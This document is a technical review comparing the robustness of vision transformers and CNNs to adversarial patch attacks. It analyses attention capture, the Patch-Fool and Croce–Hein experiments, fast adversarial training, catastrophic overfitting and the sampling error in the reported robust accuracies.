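Suppose a patch covers token p. In the first layer, the other tokens' queries, keys and values stay as they were. If p's score rises, the other weights all shrink in the same proportion, so the output for any other token i is

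$$o_i=\alpha_{ip}v_p+(1-\alpha_{ip})\,m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the weighted average of the other values, unchanged by the attack. The output responds to $v_p$ linearly, but $\alpha_{ip}$ depends on the exponential of a score.

For example, suppose a ViT has 197 keys, one for each of its 196 tokens and one for the class token. All scores start equal, the patch's value is the scalar −1, and every other value is 1.

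| Rise in the patch's score | Weight on the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 9.3% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 43.1% | 0.14 |
| 8 | 93.8% | −0.88 |
| 10 | 99.1% | −0.98 |

With the weight stuck at 0.5%, the patch's value would have to be about −369 to bring the output down to −0.88.

In a real transformer, each layer runs several heads and adds their output to the vector a token already has. From the second layer on, the other tokens also carry some of the patch's content. But an attacker may succeed by capturing only the class token's query in enough heads, because the network predicts the class from that token.

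### One changed region in a CNN

Each 3×3 convolution spreads a change by one position in every direction, so after L layers a patch 16 pixels wide can affect a region 16 + 2L pixels wide. ResNets also shrink the grid in stages, which makes the influence spread faster. Most of the influence still stays near the patch, because more routes through the layers lead to nearby positions. Along one dimension, after three layers, a single pixel has seven routes to its own position, six to each neighbor, three to each position two steps away, and one to each position three steps away.

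ResNet-50 averages the 49 positions of its final 7×7 grid before classifying the image. Each position therefore has a weight of about 2%, whatever the image contains. In the example above, a patch that controlled one position would need a value of about −91 there to pull the average down to −0.88. A patch that controlled four positions would need about −22 in each. The architecture doesn't rule out such extreme values, so averaging makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

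Convolution also explains why ResNets are most vulnerable near the centre, even when the subject of the photograph is in a corner. A 3×3 filter covers an interior pixel at nine positions but a corner pixel at only four, and the difference compounds over the layers. Gu and colleagues suggest the same cause. In a ViT, every query can attend to every token in the first layer, which fits the DeiTs' nearly even fooling rates across patch positions.

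Gu and colleagues also moved finished patches without optimising them again. A patch moved by exactly one token, horizontally or vertically, still fooled DeiT-small on about 8% of images and DeiT-tiny on about 29%. Moving it by a single pixel in one direction cut these rates to about 0.3% and 2.5% or less. On the ResNets, no shifted patch fooled the model on more than 0.7% of images. A patch on a ViT thus keeps some of its effect when it fills another token, but its success rate is much lower than the roughly 60% it achieves in its original place.

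Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, searched for the best patch location more thoroughly than Patch-Fool did. They briefly optimised a patch at each of 365 positions per image, then ran 480 more steps on the most promising fifth. Under this attack, normally trained ResNet-50 had 1.2% robust accuracy and DeiT-small had 0%. Patch-Fool had left ResNet-50 with 24.0%, so much of the CNN's apparent advantage came from the weaker search.

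### When one key can capture every query

Lovisotto and colleagues studied attention capture in an artificial setting simple enough to analyse. They drew token vectors at random, with mean μ and variance 1 in each of d features, and set $W_Q=-wI$ and $W_K=wI$, where I is the identity matrix. The attacker may change each feature of one token by at most ε. The attack succeeds if at least 95% of the queries give that token's key an attention weight of 0.99 or more.

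The necessary ε falls as the weights w, the dimension d and the mean μ grow. The score formula shows why. Subtracting ε from every feature of the attacked token raises its score with query j by

$$\frac{w^2\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\sum_{r=1}^{d}x_{jr}\;\approx\; w^2\varepsilon\,\mu\sqrt d$$

The sum also has a random part of about $w^2\varepsilon$, which can be positive or negative. If μ is zero, only this part remains, so the change raises the score for about half the queries and lowers it for the rest. If μ is well above $1/\sqrt d$, the score rises for nearly all of them. Geometrically, an off-centre input puts the queries in one cluster and the keys in another, so moving one key towards the queries brings it closer to all of them.

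Lovisotto and colleagues argue that trained ViTs meet all three conditions. Their keys have many dimensions, and the normalisation layers before self-attention usually include a learned shift that leaves the inputs off-centre. The counterpart of w is the largest singular value σ of $W_QW_K^\top$, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It limits how far a change in token j can move a score:

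$$|\Delta z_{ij}|\le \frac{\sigma\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta x_j\rVert}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Their measurements show that normal training makes this limit much looser.

| Layer | Untrained | ViT-B, trained | DeiT-B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 60.96 | 175.28 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 65.86 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.76 | 54.19 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.88 | 44.95 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 29.36 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.83 | 28.72 |

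A large singular value makes capture possible, but the patch must also produce a change in the right direction. DeiT-B's singular values are three to eight times as large as ViT-B's, yet DeiT-B kept more accuracy under Attention-Fool. The largest singular value alone therefore poorly predicts which ViT is weaker.

*SpecFormer* (2024) penalises the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices in every head and layer during training, to limit how far an attack can move the output of self-attention. Attacking such a network with patches would test the singular-value explanation more directly than comparing existing models would.

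### Why plain PGD can miss the attention weights

The derivative of a softmax weight α with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), which is close to zero when the weight is near 0 or 1. This gradient measures only the effect of a very small change in the score. At the example's weight of 0.5%, raising the score by 0.1 adds about 0.05 percentage points to the weight, but raising it by 8 adds 93.

Lovisotto and colleagues measured this effect in trained networks. By the product rule, the gradient of self-attention has one term for changes in the weights and another for changes in the values. In the first six layers, the weight term was typically about 20 times smaller than the value term. Their longer table, which covers six ViTs and DeiTs, shows that the median ratio of the weight term to the value term rose from between 0.03 and 0.08 in the first eight layers to between 0.10 and 0.47 in the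 last layer. Plain PGD therefore works mainly through the values, especially in the early layers, and may never find a change large enough to capture attention.

Attention-Fool gets around this problem by attacking the attention scores directly, but an attack without an attention term can also succeed. Croce and Hein attacked DeiT-B with a patch in the same corner, using a version of PGD that adapts its step size and a loss that compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class. Accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 13.1% under Attention-Fool. Either the patch drew attention without a loss term for it, or it did enough damage through the values. In both cases, small gradients through the attention weights do not protect a ViT from an ordinary attack that optimises well.

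### Attention measured under attack

Gu and colleagues looked for capture using the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, a measure that works on both architectures. They computed how much of the total gradient fell inside a one-token patch and how often the patch contained the largest gradient in the image. The figures below use the gradient for the correct class.

| Model | Share of gradient inside the patch | Patch contains the largest gradient |
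|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 1.98% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.42% | 0.17% |
| DeiT-tiny | 1.04% | 3.67% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.24% | 0.01% |

One token covers 0.51% of the image, so the patch's share of the gradient is about four times its share of the area on DeiT-small and slightly less than its share of the area on ResNet-50. The difference fits attention capture but is weak evidence for it, because a gradient measures sensitivity to a further change rather than attention, and 98% of DeiT-small's gradient still lies outside the patch. Gu and colleagues also used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to trace the output back to the input. In their pictures the patch draws attention on the DeiTs, but the paper gives no average weight.

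*DRIFT* (2026) reports attention weights measured in π0, a robot-control model that takes both images and text. A patch covered 3.5% of the image tokens. Without the patch, the token for the word "bowl" gave that region 1.7% of its attention to the image. With the patch, it gave the region 28–33% over the first three steps of a failed attempt to pick up the bowl. The shift is large, but it was measured for only one word and in a different kind of network from those this report covers.

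Faint changes to the whole image shift attention much less than a patch does. In the maps Fu and colleagues show, DeiT-small's attention hardly changes under PGD with ε = 0.003 but changes strongly under Patch-Fool. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) reports average correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between DeiT-small's attention maps before and after three kinds of faint attack. The strong change under Patch-Fool is less surprising, because that attack explicitly rewards attention to the patch.

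None of this establishes that captured attention causes the errors, since a patch might draw attention but cause the errors in another way. Lovisotto and colleagues come closest to showing causation with DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a CNN into a transformer. They optimised patches only to attract attention in the first transformer layer. On the version with a ResNet-101, this reduced mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 54.4 to 2.1. A patch of the same size optimised only against the detector's output reduced it only to 31.8. With a ResNet-50, the attention-only patch was also stronger, at 29.5 against 34.9, but this advantage disappeared when the patch shrank from 64×64 to 48×48 pixels. Capturing attention can therefore be enough to break a network, although Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that DETR may be unusually fragile where the CNN meets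 the transformer.

### Is self-attention the cause?

If capture is the problem, limiting it should make a ViT more robust. Gu and colleagues tried this with Smoothed Attention, which divides every score by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}/T}}$$

In the 197-key example, a score rise of 8 gives the patch a weight of 21.8% with T = 2, down from 93.8%. The attacker needs twice the rise to get the same weight.

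Smoothed Attention made DeiT and the hybrid LeViT more robust to patches with little loss of clean accuracy. It barely helped Swin, which confines attention to local windows. This pattern supports the capture explanation, because smoothing helped mainly in the models where one token can reach many queries. The mathematical argument is weaker. Smoothing changes the clean output too, so it can move the attacked output further from the original clean output when a patch has hardly moved attention, although Gu and colleagues state that smoothing always reduces this distance.

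Mixer provides further evidence that self-attention causes the weakness. It combines tokens with weights that do not depend on the image, and a patch fooled it about as often as it fooled ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues take this as confirmation, but replacing self-attention also changes much else about what a network learns. Results from one Mixer model therefore cannot separate the effect of attention capture from the effects of those other differences.

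Softmax attention alone is not enough to produce the weakness, because Swin also uses it and was about as robust as the CNNs to a patch the size of one ViT token. By the same arithmetic as before, a key needs a score about 8.5 above the rest to take 99% of a query's attention in Swin's 49-token windows, compared with 9.9 among 197 keys. Capturing one query is slightly easier in Swin, so any protection must come from the small number of queries that a patch can reach in each layer. Gu and colleagues also attribute the result to local windows. However, Swin's first tokens are only 4×4 pixels, so a 16×16 patch fills sixteen of them, and Swin did worse than a plain ViT against Shao's larger reusable patches.

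The best-supported cause is therefore the combination of weights that depend on the image and a reach that covers all of it, which is narrower than attention in general. The evidence for this cause comes mostly from small patches.

### What ℓ∞ training could change

ℓ∞ adversarial training rewards a network whose output hardly responds when every pixel value moves a little. It may reduce the response of the attention scores as well, but that need not stop a patch. Suppose training has limited the rise in a token's score to 0.31 when its pixel values move by 4/255. In the 197-key example, such a rise lifts the token's weight from 0.5% to 0.7%, which is harmless, so training has little reason to reduce it further. If the response were linear, a patch that moved each value by 0.5, about 32 times as far, would raise the score by 9.9 and take 99% of the attention.

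Attention scores do not respond linearly to changes in the input. Normalisation layers limit the length of the vectors that enter self-attention, which caps the scores at a level that depends on the singular values of $W_QW_K^\top$. If ℓ∞ training shrinks these singular values, it lowers the cap and also protects against a large change in one token, but if it only flattens the response close to the training images, the scores can still rise steeply further from those images.

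One reason to expect the less helpful outcome is that the PGD attack used in training also follows gradients that mostly ignore the attention weights. It may therefore rarely produce images on which one token captures attention, so the network would get little training in resisting them. Attention maps barely changed under faint attacks, which is consistent with this argument, but those attacks changed pixels by only about 0.003, a fifth of the usual training limit of 4/255.

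In a CNN, ℓ∞ training can likewise reduce the response to small changes without limiting the response to large ones, but a CNN has no attention weights to protect. The ViT should therefore remain more vulnerable if a patch can still capture its attention after training, though lowering the maximum attention score could narrow or remove the gap.

Croce and Hein found that, on a normally trained DeiT-small, patches aligned with the token grid reached much higher loss than patches centred where four tokens meet. Capture would produce this difference, because an aligned patch controls a whole key. The difference disappeared in a DeiT-small adversarially trained at ε = 4/255. The most damaging patches in that model were those on distinctive features of the object, as in an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50.

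Adversarial training also changed the class token's attention in the last layer. In the normally trained DeiT-small, most heads had sparse, similar maps, while in the ℓ∞-trained model different heads covered different parts of the object. These maps come from clean images, so they don't show where attention goes when a patch is present. Croce and Hein also found that adversarial training removed stray tokens with unusually large keys from XCiT, another transformer. Large keys could attract attention in an ordinary ViT, but XCiT computes attention between feature channels instead of tokens, so this result may not carry over to DeiT.

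*PatchGuard* (2025), which uses a ViT to find anomalies in images, reports that attention was spread over more tokens after adversarial training. In both the normally trained and the adversarially trained model, images with more widely spread attention were harder to attack. This fits the idea behind Smoothed Attention, but the correlation was measured across groups of brain scans, and the attacks did not use patches.

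*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed analysis, but of a ViT fine-tuned on blurred or noisy images rather than on images altered by an attacker. It measures the entropy of the model's attention, which is zero when a token attends to only one other and highest when it attends to all equally. Fine-tuning on blur changed how attention responded to blurred images, while fine-tuning on noise had less effect.

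None of these works measures how much attention an adversarial patch captures in an ℓ∞-trained ViT, or the singular values of the model's query and key matrices. The idea that ℓ∞ training weakens attention capture is therefore a hypothesis, with some indirect support from Croce and Hein's loss maps. Researchers could make both measurements on an existing model, the ℓ∞-trained DeiT-small that Croce and Hein took from Bai and colleagues.

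## The direct comparison of adversarially trained models under patch attack

In an appendix to the Patch-Fool paper, Fu and colleagues tested whether ViTs remain weaker than CNNs under patch attack after ℓ∞ adversarial training. They trained DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 this way on ImageNet, then attacked both with Patch-Fool, placing the patches by attention on the ViT and by saliency on the CNN. The training made both networks more robust to patches. ResNet-18 remained clearly more robust than DeiT-tiny when the attack overwrote two, three or four tokens, but the two were almost equally robust when it overwrote only one.

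They used fast adversarial training (FAT), a cheap procedure that sometimes fails, so the result is only informative if the training worked.

### Fast adversarial training, step by step

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a single attack step per image can be enough to train a robust network if the attack starts from a random point. For each batch of images, the trainer does the following:

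1. Draw a random perturbation δ, with every value uniform between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and move every value of δ by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip every value of δ back to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Compute the loss on x + δ with the correct label, and update the weights to reduce it.

The recommended step size is α = 1.25ε, or 5/255 when ε is 4/255. If the loss rises with a pixel value, a perturbation that starts at 2/255 moves to 7/255 and is clipped to 4/255. One that starts at −3/255 moves to 2/255 and stays there. Because the starting points are uniformly distributed, 62.5% of the values end at the limit, and the others end between 1/255 and 4/255 in the direction that raises the loss.

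Fast adversarial training (FAT) needs two gradient computations per weight update, while adversarial training with seven PGD steps needs eight. With it, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 in 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards. The model had 30.2% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts. An earlier shortcut, "free" adversarial training, uses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update. It reached 31.1% but took 52 hours.

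Wong and colleagues describe FAT as just as effective as PGD training, but in their CIFAR-10 results FAT reached 46.1% robust accuracy, compared with 50.7% for seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups. A comparison based on FAT may therefore slightly understate what full adversarial training can do.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also lead to what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs, a reasonably robust network may lose all its accuracy under PGD while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, whether this happened depended on the attack's starting point and step size.

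| Starting perturbation | Step size | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 0.0% |

In both failed runs, the attack pushes nearly every perturbation value to the limit, because a step of ε from zero or 2ε from any starting point ends there. Wong and colleagues argue that such a network learns to resist only these extreme perturbations and is never trained on the ones in between. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the damaging perturbations tended to have values further inside the limit than those for a successfully trained network.

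A five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images is enough to detect the collapse. The run with the largest step size had 40.4% robust accuracy when training was stopped just before the collapse.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains the benefit of the random start differently. A single full step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear within the allowed range. The paper proves that starting at random makes the perturbation smaller on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With α = 1.25ε, the root-mean-square change per value is about 0.89ε, compared with ε for a full step from zero. The paper also shows that a random start does not prevent the collapse when ε is larger.

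*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the ability to recover from a collapse matters more than the random start. In its experiments, single-step training without a random start produced a robust network as long as a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. Ordinary fast adversarial training overfitted after about 15,000 batches. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) says that many later remedies work but don't adequately explain why the collapse happens.

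The evidence on ViTs is mixed. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, applied FAT to nineteen transformers on ImageNet at ε = 2/255. Large models such as CaiT-S36 got worse after a certain point in training, while the much smaller CaiT-XXS24 improved throughout. They also repeated one training run three times and found it very unstable, with accuracy occasionally dropping to zero. *Blacksmith* (2023) reports that remedies developed for CNNs work poorly on ViTs, and proposes randomly choosing between a single-step and a two-step attack during training.

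However, *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) found that even plain single-step training of ViTs did not collapse. *SORA* (2026) also describes ViTs as less prone to collapse, based on a measure of how much the loss surface distorts during training. The measure stayed close to 1 (little distortion) for a small ViT but could fall to about 0.7 for ResNets. *SORA* tested ViTs only on small datasets, including CIFAR-10, because ImageNet required too much compute. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since Wu and colleagues saw collapse mainly in large transformers.

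DeiT-tiny is a small model, and the networks in the Patch-Fool appendix show no sign of collapse. After training at ε = 4/255, DeiT-tiny kept 41.8% robust accuracy under PGD at 2/255, and ResNet-18 kept 37.2%. Fu and colleagues don't report PGD results at the training limit of 4/255. But the damaging perturbations in a collapsed network tend to lie well inside that limit, so an attack at half the limit should have found many of them.

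### Robust accuracy with one to four tokens attacked

The table gives robust accuracy in percent. Fu and colleagues trained both networks at ε = 2/255 and at 4/255, but they report only the 4/255 results for ResNet-18.

| Model and training | PGD, 0.2/255 | PGD, 2/255 | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny, normal | 44.11 | 0.08 | 4.01 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
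| DeiT-tiny, FAT at 2/255 | 63.26 | 40.06 | 19.75 | 5.85 | 1.88 | 0.52 |
| DeiT-tiny, FAT at 4/255 | 64.46 | 41.83 | 22.48 | 6.25 | 2.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18, normal | 30.49 | 0 | 12.66 | 2.60 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18, FAT at 4/255 | 58.57 | 37.18 | 23.48 | 11.58 | 6.09 | 2.69 |

ℓ∞ training clearly gives some protection against patches, although nothing in its objective guarantees this. With one token attacked, DeiT-tiny's accuracy rises more than fivefold and ResNet-18's nearly doubles. The protection is still poor in absolute terms. An attacker who controls two tokens, about 1% of the image, leaves DeiT-tiny with 6% accuracy and ResNet-18 with 12%.

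Fu and colleagues point out that adversarial training helped much more against PGD than against patches. DeiT-tiny gained 41.8 points under PGD at 2/255 and 18.5 points under the one-token patch. This makes sense because the PGD attack stays inside the set of perturbations the network trained on, while the patch attack can go far outside it.

The ranking still depends on the attack. DeiT-tiny leads by 4.65 points under PGD at 2/255, while ResNet-18 leads under every patch attack, so a comparison under PGD alone would favor the network that is weaker against patches. Wu and colleagues also found, with FAT at 2/255, that the transformers were consistently more robust than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 under a 100-step PGD attack.

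Adversarial training reduced ResNet-18's lead over DeiT-tiny under one-token attacks from 8.65 points to 1.00, because DeiT-tiny gained more. Under two-token attacks, ResNet-18 gained more, and its lead grew from 2.48 points to 5.33. When both models are adversarially trained, overwriting two tokens on DeiT-tiny leaves about the same accuracy as overwriting three squares of the same size on ResNet-18 (6.25% and 6.09%), and overwriting three tokens leaves about the same accuracy as overwriting four squares (2.64% and 2.69%).

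DeiT-tiny's large one-token gain is consistent with the idea that ℓ∞ training weakens attention capture, though Fu and colleagues did not measure attention in the trained networks. Any such protection could weaken quickly as the attacker adds tokens. In the earlier example of 197 keys with equal scores, if training limits the rise in a patched token's score to 3, one patched token gets 9.3% of the attention and two get 17.1% between them. If the score could rise by 8, one token would get 93.8% and two would get 96.8%. The second token therefore adds more to the attacker's share of attention when the network limits attention capture. But a second overwritten square also gives the attacker more influence in a CNN, so this arithmetic alone does not explain why ResNet-18 performs better.

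Doubling ε made little difference. Training DeiT-tiny at 2/255 raised its one-token accuracy by 15.7 points, and doubling ε to 4/255 added another 2.7. With two tokens, the larger ε added only 0.4 points. Fu and colleagues conclude that stronger adversarial training gives better robustness against both PGD and patches. All six columns move in that direction, but most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. There are also no results for ResNet-18 at 2/255, so we don't know how training strength affects the gap between the architectures.

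### Sampling error

A one-point lead could easily come from the choice of test images. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two robust accuracies, n is the number of test images and the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The main experiments used 2,500 images. The appendix doesn't give the number of images, but its percentages suggest the same set. All but two of the robust accuracies in the table above correspond to a whole number of images out of 2,496, which is 39 batches of 64. The experimenters probably ran the 2,500 images in batches of 64 and dropped the four left over.

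With n = 2,500, the results are as follows.

| Tokens attacked | ResNet-18's lead, normal training | ResNet-18's lead, FAT at 4/255 | Standard error after FAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.65 points | 1.00 point | 1.19 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 5.33 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 3.45 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.97 | 0.37 |

After FAT, ResNet-18's one-token lead is smaller than its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1.3-point lead for DeiT-tiny to a 3.3-point lead for ResNet-18. The other three leads are all more than five times their standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to the choice of test images.

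Both networks were presumably tested on the same images, so the samples are not independent. An image that is easy for one network is often easy for the other, which would make the true standard error smaller, but probably not small enough to make the one-token lead of about 25 images statistically significant. For that to happen in a paired test, their results would have to differ on fewer than about 160 of the 2,500 images. They would differ on about 885 if the networks' successes were unrelated, and two architectures this different are unlikely to agree closely enough to bring that number below 160.

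Fu and colleagues write that DeiT-tiny is still more vulnerable than ResNet-18 under the same number of attacked tokens. Their data support this for two or more tokens. For one token, they are compatible with a small lead for either network. (Dividing by clean accuracy would widen ResNet-18's lead, since DeiT-tiny classifies more clean images correctly.)

The changes in the gap between ResNet-18 and DeiT-tiny also exceed sampling error. The one-token gap narrowed by 7.65 points (standard error about 1.4), and the two-token gap widened by 2.85 points (standard error about 0.9). The two-token gap shrank as a ratio, however. Before adversarial training, ResNet-18 classified about 65 images correctly under the two-token attack and DeiT-tiny only 3, a ratio of more than 20. Afterwards the counts were about 289 and 156, a ratio of 1.9. The initial gap in points could only be small because both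 networks' accuracy under this attack was close to zero.

The appendix's baseline accuracy of 0.10% for the normally trained ResNet-18 with three tokens attacked is probably a misprint. The main text gives 0.40% for what appears to be the same experiment, which corresponds to ten of the 2,496 images, whereas no whole number of images rounds to 0.10%. The lower figure would also mean that accuracy rose slightly when the attacker overwrote a fourth token. If the baseline is 0.40%, ResNet-18 led by 0.40 percentage points with three tokens attacked before adversarial training. This correction doesn't affect the results after training.

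### Training runs, attacks and recipes

The standard errors above account only for the choice of test images. Retraining the same network with a different random seed would give somewhat different weights, but Fu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Wong and colleagues trained their version of FAT with ten seeds on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, and found a standard deviation of 0.75 points in robust accuracy. The standard deviation was 36 points for an older single-step method with a different random start and step size.

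The two-token lead of 5.33 points would be within two standard errors of zero if each network's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. That is more than the MNIST figure for FAT, but the instability that Wu and colleagues saw on ImageNet makes it hard to rule out. The leads with three and four tokens don't help rule it out, because they come from the same two trained networks and an unlucky run of DeiT-tiny would have affected all of them.

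Fu and colleagues may also not have attacked DeiT-tiny as strongly as they could have. In the appendix, the baseline for the normally trained DeiT-tiny is identical, for all four token counts, to the result of an earlier experiment that placed patches by attention but left out the attention loss. It is unclear whether they also left out this loss when they attacked the adversarially trained DeiT-tiny. On a normally trained DeiT-base, adding the loss together with the gradient correction cut one-token accuracy by a relative 14% or so. The same relative drop would lower the adversarially trained DeiT-tiny from 22.5% to about 19.3%, and ResNet-18's one-token lead would then be about four points, well outside sampling error.

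A better search for the patch location would probably favour DeiT-tiny instead. Patch-Fool tries only the most salient squares on a ResNet. Croce and Hein's more thorough search removed most of the accuracy that a normally trained ResNet-50 had kept under Patch-Fool, while DeiT-small had little accuracy left to lose. If the attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-18 also missed the best locations, part of the ResNet-18's lead comes from a weak attack. These two possible biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either is for this pair of networks. A second patch attack on the same weights would have helped a lot.

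The training recipe is also unclear. Fu and colleagues write that they applied FAT "on top of" DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18, which suggests they started from the official pretrained weights, but they don't say so explicitly. The appendix doesn't give the number of epochs, the optimiser or the data augmentation. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 60.1%, higher than the 55.5% of the larger ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues trained at the same ε, so the two recipes must have differed in some important way.

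Starting weights matter because the official DeiT and ResNet models were trained with very different recipes. DeiT's recipe includes CutMix, which made a ResNet-50 much more robust to texture patches in Bai and colleagues' tests. If ResNet-18 started from weights trained without such augmentation, the comparison may understate how robust a CNN can be.

The training recipe could equally have held DeiT-tiny back, since Fu and colleagues used a procedure that Wong and colleagues had developed on CNNs and don't describe any changes for DeiT. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) argues that earlier work gave an incomplete and biased picture of how robust adversarially trained ViTs are, because researchers had not properly studied how to train them. It tests a range of training techniques and proposes a recipe specifically for ViTs.

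Even without these problems, the experiment covers only one pair of small networks and one low-compute form of ℓ∞ training. A result for the smallest pair is weak evidence about larger ones, because the one-token gap between normally trained networks almost disappeared in the largest pair when the attack was run without the attention loss. Neither network was trained on patches, so the results don't show which architecture would learn more from them.

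Wu and colleagues trained nineteen transformers and two ResNets with FAT on ImageNet, using the same image size, number of epochs and data augmentation for every model. These networks would make a much better test set. Attacking them with patches would remove the doubt about the training recipe and show whether the ranking depends on model size, although the models that train unstably would still need repeated runs.

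### Later work

The Patch-Fool comparison seems to have no published replication. Recent work on patch attacks against ViTs mostly addresses other questions. Cools and colleagues studied whether a type of patch attack developed for CNNs carries over to ViTs, and *STRAP-ViT* proposes defending ViTs by transforming suspicious tokens.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It tests ten ImageNet classifiers, including transformers, under patches combined with natural noise, and found the transformers markedly more resilient. Patches alone fooled ViT-B/16 on 0.71% of images and Swin-tiny on 0.67%. Adding noise to the image raised these rates to as much as 5.70% and 10.75%.

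That is the opposite of the order under Patch-Fool, but the attacks must differ enormously in strength. Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small on most images with a single optimised token, so a patch that fools a ViT less than 1% of the time barely tests its weakness to patches. The result shows that ViTs can look very robust to patches when the attack is weak, but it doesn't show how adversarially trained networks compare under a strong one.

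## Adversarially trained models tested under other unseen attacks

Like the Patch-Fool appendix, Croce and Hein tested adversarially trained networks against a strong patch attack. Their networks were larger and ℓ∞-trained, and the ViT was more robust than the ResNet. They also ran several other attacks on the same networks, so their results show how well robustness to those attacks predicts robustness to patches. This is useful because the best-trained ViTs and CNNs have published results only for those other attacks.

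### A second patch test, with a different order

The test used 1,000 ImageNet images and one 16×16 patch per image, with the thorough position search that had reduced the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-50 to almost zero. DeiT-small and one of the ResNet-50s came from Bai and colleagues. XCiT-S and WideResNet-50-2, a ResNet with wider layers, came from other groups. Croce and Hein trained the rest: a second ResNet-50, a modified ResNet-50, and ConvNeXt-T, a CNN that borrows many features from transformers but not self-attention.

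The table gives robust accuracy in percent. All seven networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so only the first column shows an attack they trained on. The perturbation limits are 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1. "100 pixels" means the attacker may set any 100 pixels to any values, and "frame" is a border two pixels wide.

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | 100 pixels | Patch | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
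| ResNet-50 (Bai and colleagues) | 36.7 | 15.6 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 (retrained) | 36.7 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 24.3 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.2 | 20.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 16.4 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 (modified) | 44.0 | 34.3 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 18.7 |
| DeiT-small | 35.6 | 40.1 | 21.7 | 24.5 | 21.4 | 25.8 |
| XCiT-S | 41.7 | 45.3 | 22.2 | 20.8 | 18.7 | 21.6 |

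Under the patch attack, DeiT-small leads the first ResNet-50 by 6.9 points (about four standard errors) and the retrained ResNet-50 by 5.1 points (nearly three). Clean accuracy doesn't explain these leads, because DeiT-small has the lowest clean accuracy of the seven models.

But the result doesn't show that transformers are generally more robust than CNNs. ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, does as well as DeiT-small, and XCiT-S, a transformer, is too close to the retrained ResNet-50 to separate them with 1,000 images.

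This conflicts with the Patch-Fool appendix less than it seems to. In that appendix, DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 were practically tied with one token attacked, and ResNet-18 had a clear lead only with two or more. Croce and Hein used a single patch, so they didn't test the setting in which the CNN had done better. A ViT could lead under one patch and fall behind under several. Croce and Hein's more thorough search for patch positions probably also favoured the ViT.

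Croce and Hein's attack has no attention term, so it may overestimate DeiT-small's robustness. To bring DeiT-small down to the level of the two ResNet-50s, such a term would have to cut its accuracy by a relative 24% to 32%, about twice the drop it caused in a normally trained DeiT-base under Patch-Fool. Nobody has tried adding the term on this network, so a drop that large is possible, but I expect DeiT-small to keep some of its lead.

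Patches that straddled four tokens reduced the adversarially trained DeiT-small's accuracy to 22.5%, compared with 24.7% for patches that filled one token. An attack restricted to whole tokens, like Patch-Fool, therefore misses some successful patches on such a network.

### Scattered pixels and solid squares

All five CNNs kept less accuracy when the attack could change up to 100 scattered pixels than under the patch, which covers 256. The first ResNet-50 kept 5.7% under the 100-pixel attack and 14.5% under the patch. Both transformers kept less accuracy under the patch, but the differences of two to three points could be due to chance.

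The scattered-pixel attack relies mostly on random search, with up to 50,000 queries per image, while the patch attack uses gradients throughout. A better search would probably lower all the scattered-pixel figures. That would strengthen the pattern in the CNNs but could reverse the small differences in the transformers.

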